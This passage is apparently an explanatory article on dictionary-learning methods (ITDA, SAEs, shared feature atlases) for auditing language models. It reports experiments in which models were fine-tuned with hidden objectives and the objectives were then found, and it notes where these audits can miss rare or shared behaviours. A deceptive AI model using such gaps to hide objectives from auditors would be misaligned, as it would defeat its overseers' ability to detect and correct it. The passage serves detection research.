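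ITDA doesn't average activations, so it can store a rare one the first time it appears. But it stores an activation only if the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, and a rare behaviour that only slightly changes an otherwise ordinary activation may not raise the error enough. Cropping the dictionary to a fixed size can also discard a stored activation later.

ITDA's small training sample also limits it. The sample used for smaller language models is 1.2 million tokens, in which a behaviour as rare as the one above would occur 0.24 times on average, so the sample would have only about a 21% chance of containing it. Training ITDA takes so little compute that an auditor could use far more data, or start with suspicious transcripts. If a behaviour is absent from the sample, no anchored method can store an example of it, and a free SAE would have nothing to learn it from.

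### Comparing versions of a model

Auditors often want to know what changed between two versions of a model. Directions in two separately trained models aren't directly comparable, because the same information can be represented along different axes. ITDA avoids this problem because each dictionary entry also corresponds to a position in a text. If two models process the same data, their dictionaries can share entries even when the stored vectors are unrelated.

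Leask and colleagues measure the overlap between two dictionaries by dividing the number of entries they share by the number that appear in either. Two dictionaries of 10 entries with 7 in common score 7/13, or 0.54. The researchers tested the measure on five copies of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium, trained from different starting weights. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another copy, which should be the one at the same depth. With ITDA, they found the correct layer 88% of the time on the small model and 89% on the medium one. With the best alternative, which compares activations with a fixed set of random anchors, they found it 87% and 78% of the time.

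Whole models were harder to tell apart. Copies of the same model, which differed mainly in their starting weights, scored 0.56 to 0.59, and a small and a medium model scored 0.46 to 0.47. If the dictionaries are the same size, these scores mean that copies share about 73% of their entries and different models about 63%. More than a quarter of the entries therefore differ even between copies, so an entry found in only one version of a model is weak evidence that the model's behaviour has changed.

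A shared entry is also limited evidence that the models are similar. It shows that both dictionaries failed to rebuild the activation at that point in the text, but the models may represent the text quite differently. Leask and colleagues leave the search for behavioural differences to future work. A natural next step would be to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. The baseline would be two dictionaries of the unchanged model, built with the data in different orders.

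An archetypal SAE could in principle be carried over to a new model too, by keeping the tokens in each cluster, recomputing their centroids in the new model and applying the old weights. This is untested, and there is already an equivalent method for free dictionaries. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, train a free BatchTopK dictionary jointly on four language models, with shared codes and a separate set of atoms for each model. To add a fifth model, they keep the codes fixed and fit new atoms to its activations, which takes only a linear regression. Each old atom gets a counterpart in the new model, so an auditor starts with candidate labels.

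### Audits with planted objectives

Wu and Che then used their dictionary in an audit with a known answer. They fine-tuned Mistral and Qwen models to pursue hidden objectives: promoting a fictional dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's theory of epicycles, and bringing up the Flying Spaghetti Monster. For each altered model, they subtracted what the shared dictionary could reconstruct and trained a second free SAE on the remainder. The shared dictionary is meant to capture what language models have in common, so the planted objective should stand out in the remainder.

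Wu and Che ranked the atoms of the second SAE by how much more strongly they fired on transcripts showing the objective than on control transcripts. An atom for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs (two models with three seeds each). On Mistral, the best matching atom ranked 12th in an ordinary SAE trained on the altered model and 9th in a *crosscoder*, which learns one dictionary for a pair of models. They didn't train either baseline on Qwen. Suppressing the top six directions reduced the share of audit answers showing the objective from 100% to zero, but it could also make the answers generic.

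This is strong evidence that free dictionaries can locate a planted behaviour, but the auditor's job was easier than in a real investigation. The ranking needed matched transcripts with and without the behaviour, so someone already had to know which prompts triggered it. The ranking would also miss any behaviour common to all the reference models, because that behaviour would drop out of the remainder.

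A second case used an unaltered Qwen model, so there was no planted answer to find. The remainder contained a group of atoms related to emergency powers, media suspensions and law and order. Suppressing them reduced refusals on one set of political prompts from 100% to 64%, and law-and-order framing on another set from 100% to 42%, with almost no effect on 100 unrelated prompts. Wu and Che stress that the finding depends on their four reference models, and that different ones might have absorbed the same atoms.

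The gain in this audit came from comparing models and removing what they share, not from where the atoms lay relative to the data. ITDA could support a similar procedure, since it already stores activations that its dictionary fails to explain. An auditor could build a dictionary on the original model, run the fine-tuned model's activations through it and read the texts behind any new entries. Those texts would directly link a suspected change to an example of it. With a free atom, the auditor would first have to collect the inputs that activate it.

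No published audit appears to have compared anchored and free dictionaries under controlled conditions. *AuditBench* and Anthropic's review of Claude Mythos Preview both supplied labelled SAE atoms, but neither tested whether source examples would have helped. A fair trial would use models with and without hidden objectives and randomly assign auditors to an anchored or a free dictionary with similar reconstruction error. All auditors would see the inputs that activate each atom, and half of those with the anchored dictionary would also see its source examples. Comparing how often each group identified a hidden objective, and how often it reported one in a model that had none, would separate the value of the constraint from the value of the examples.
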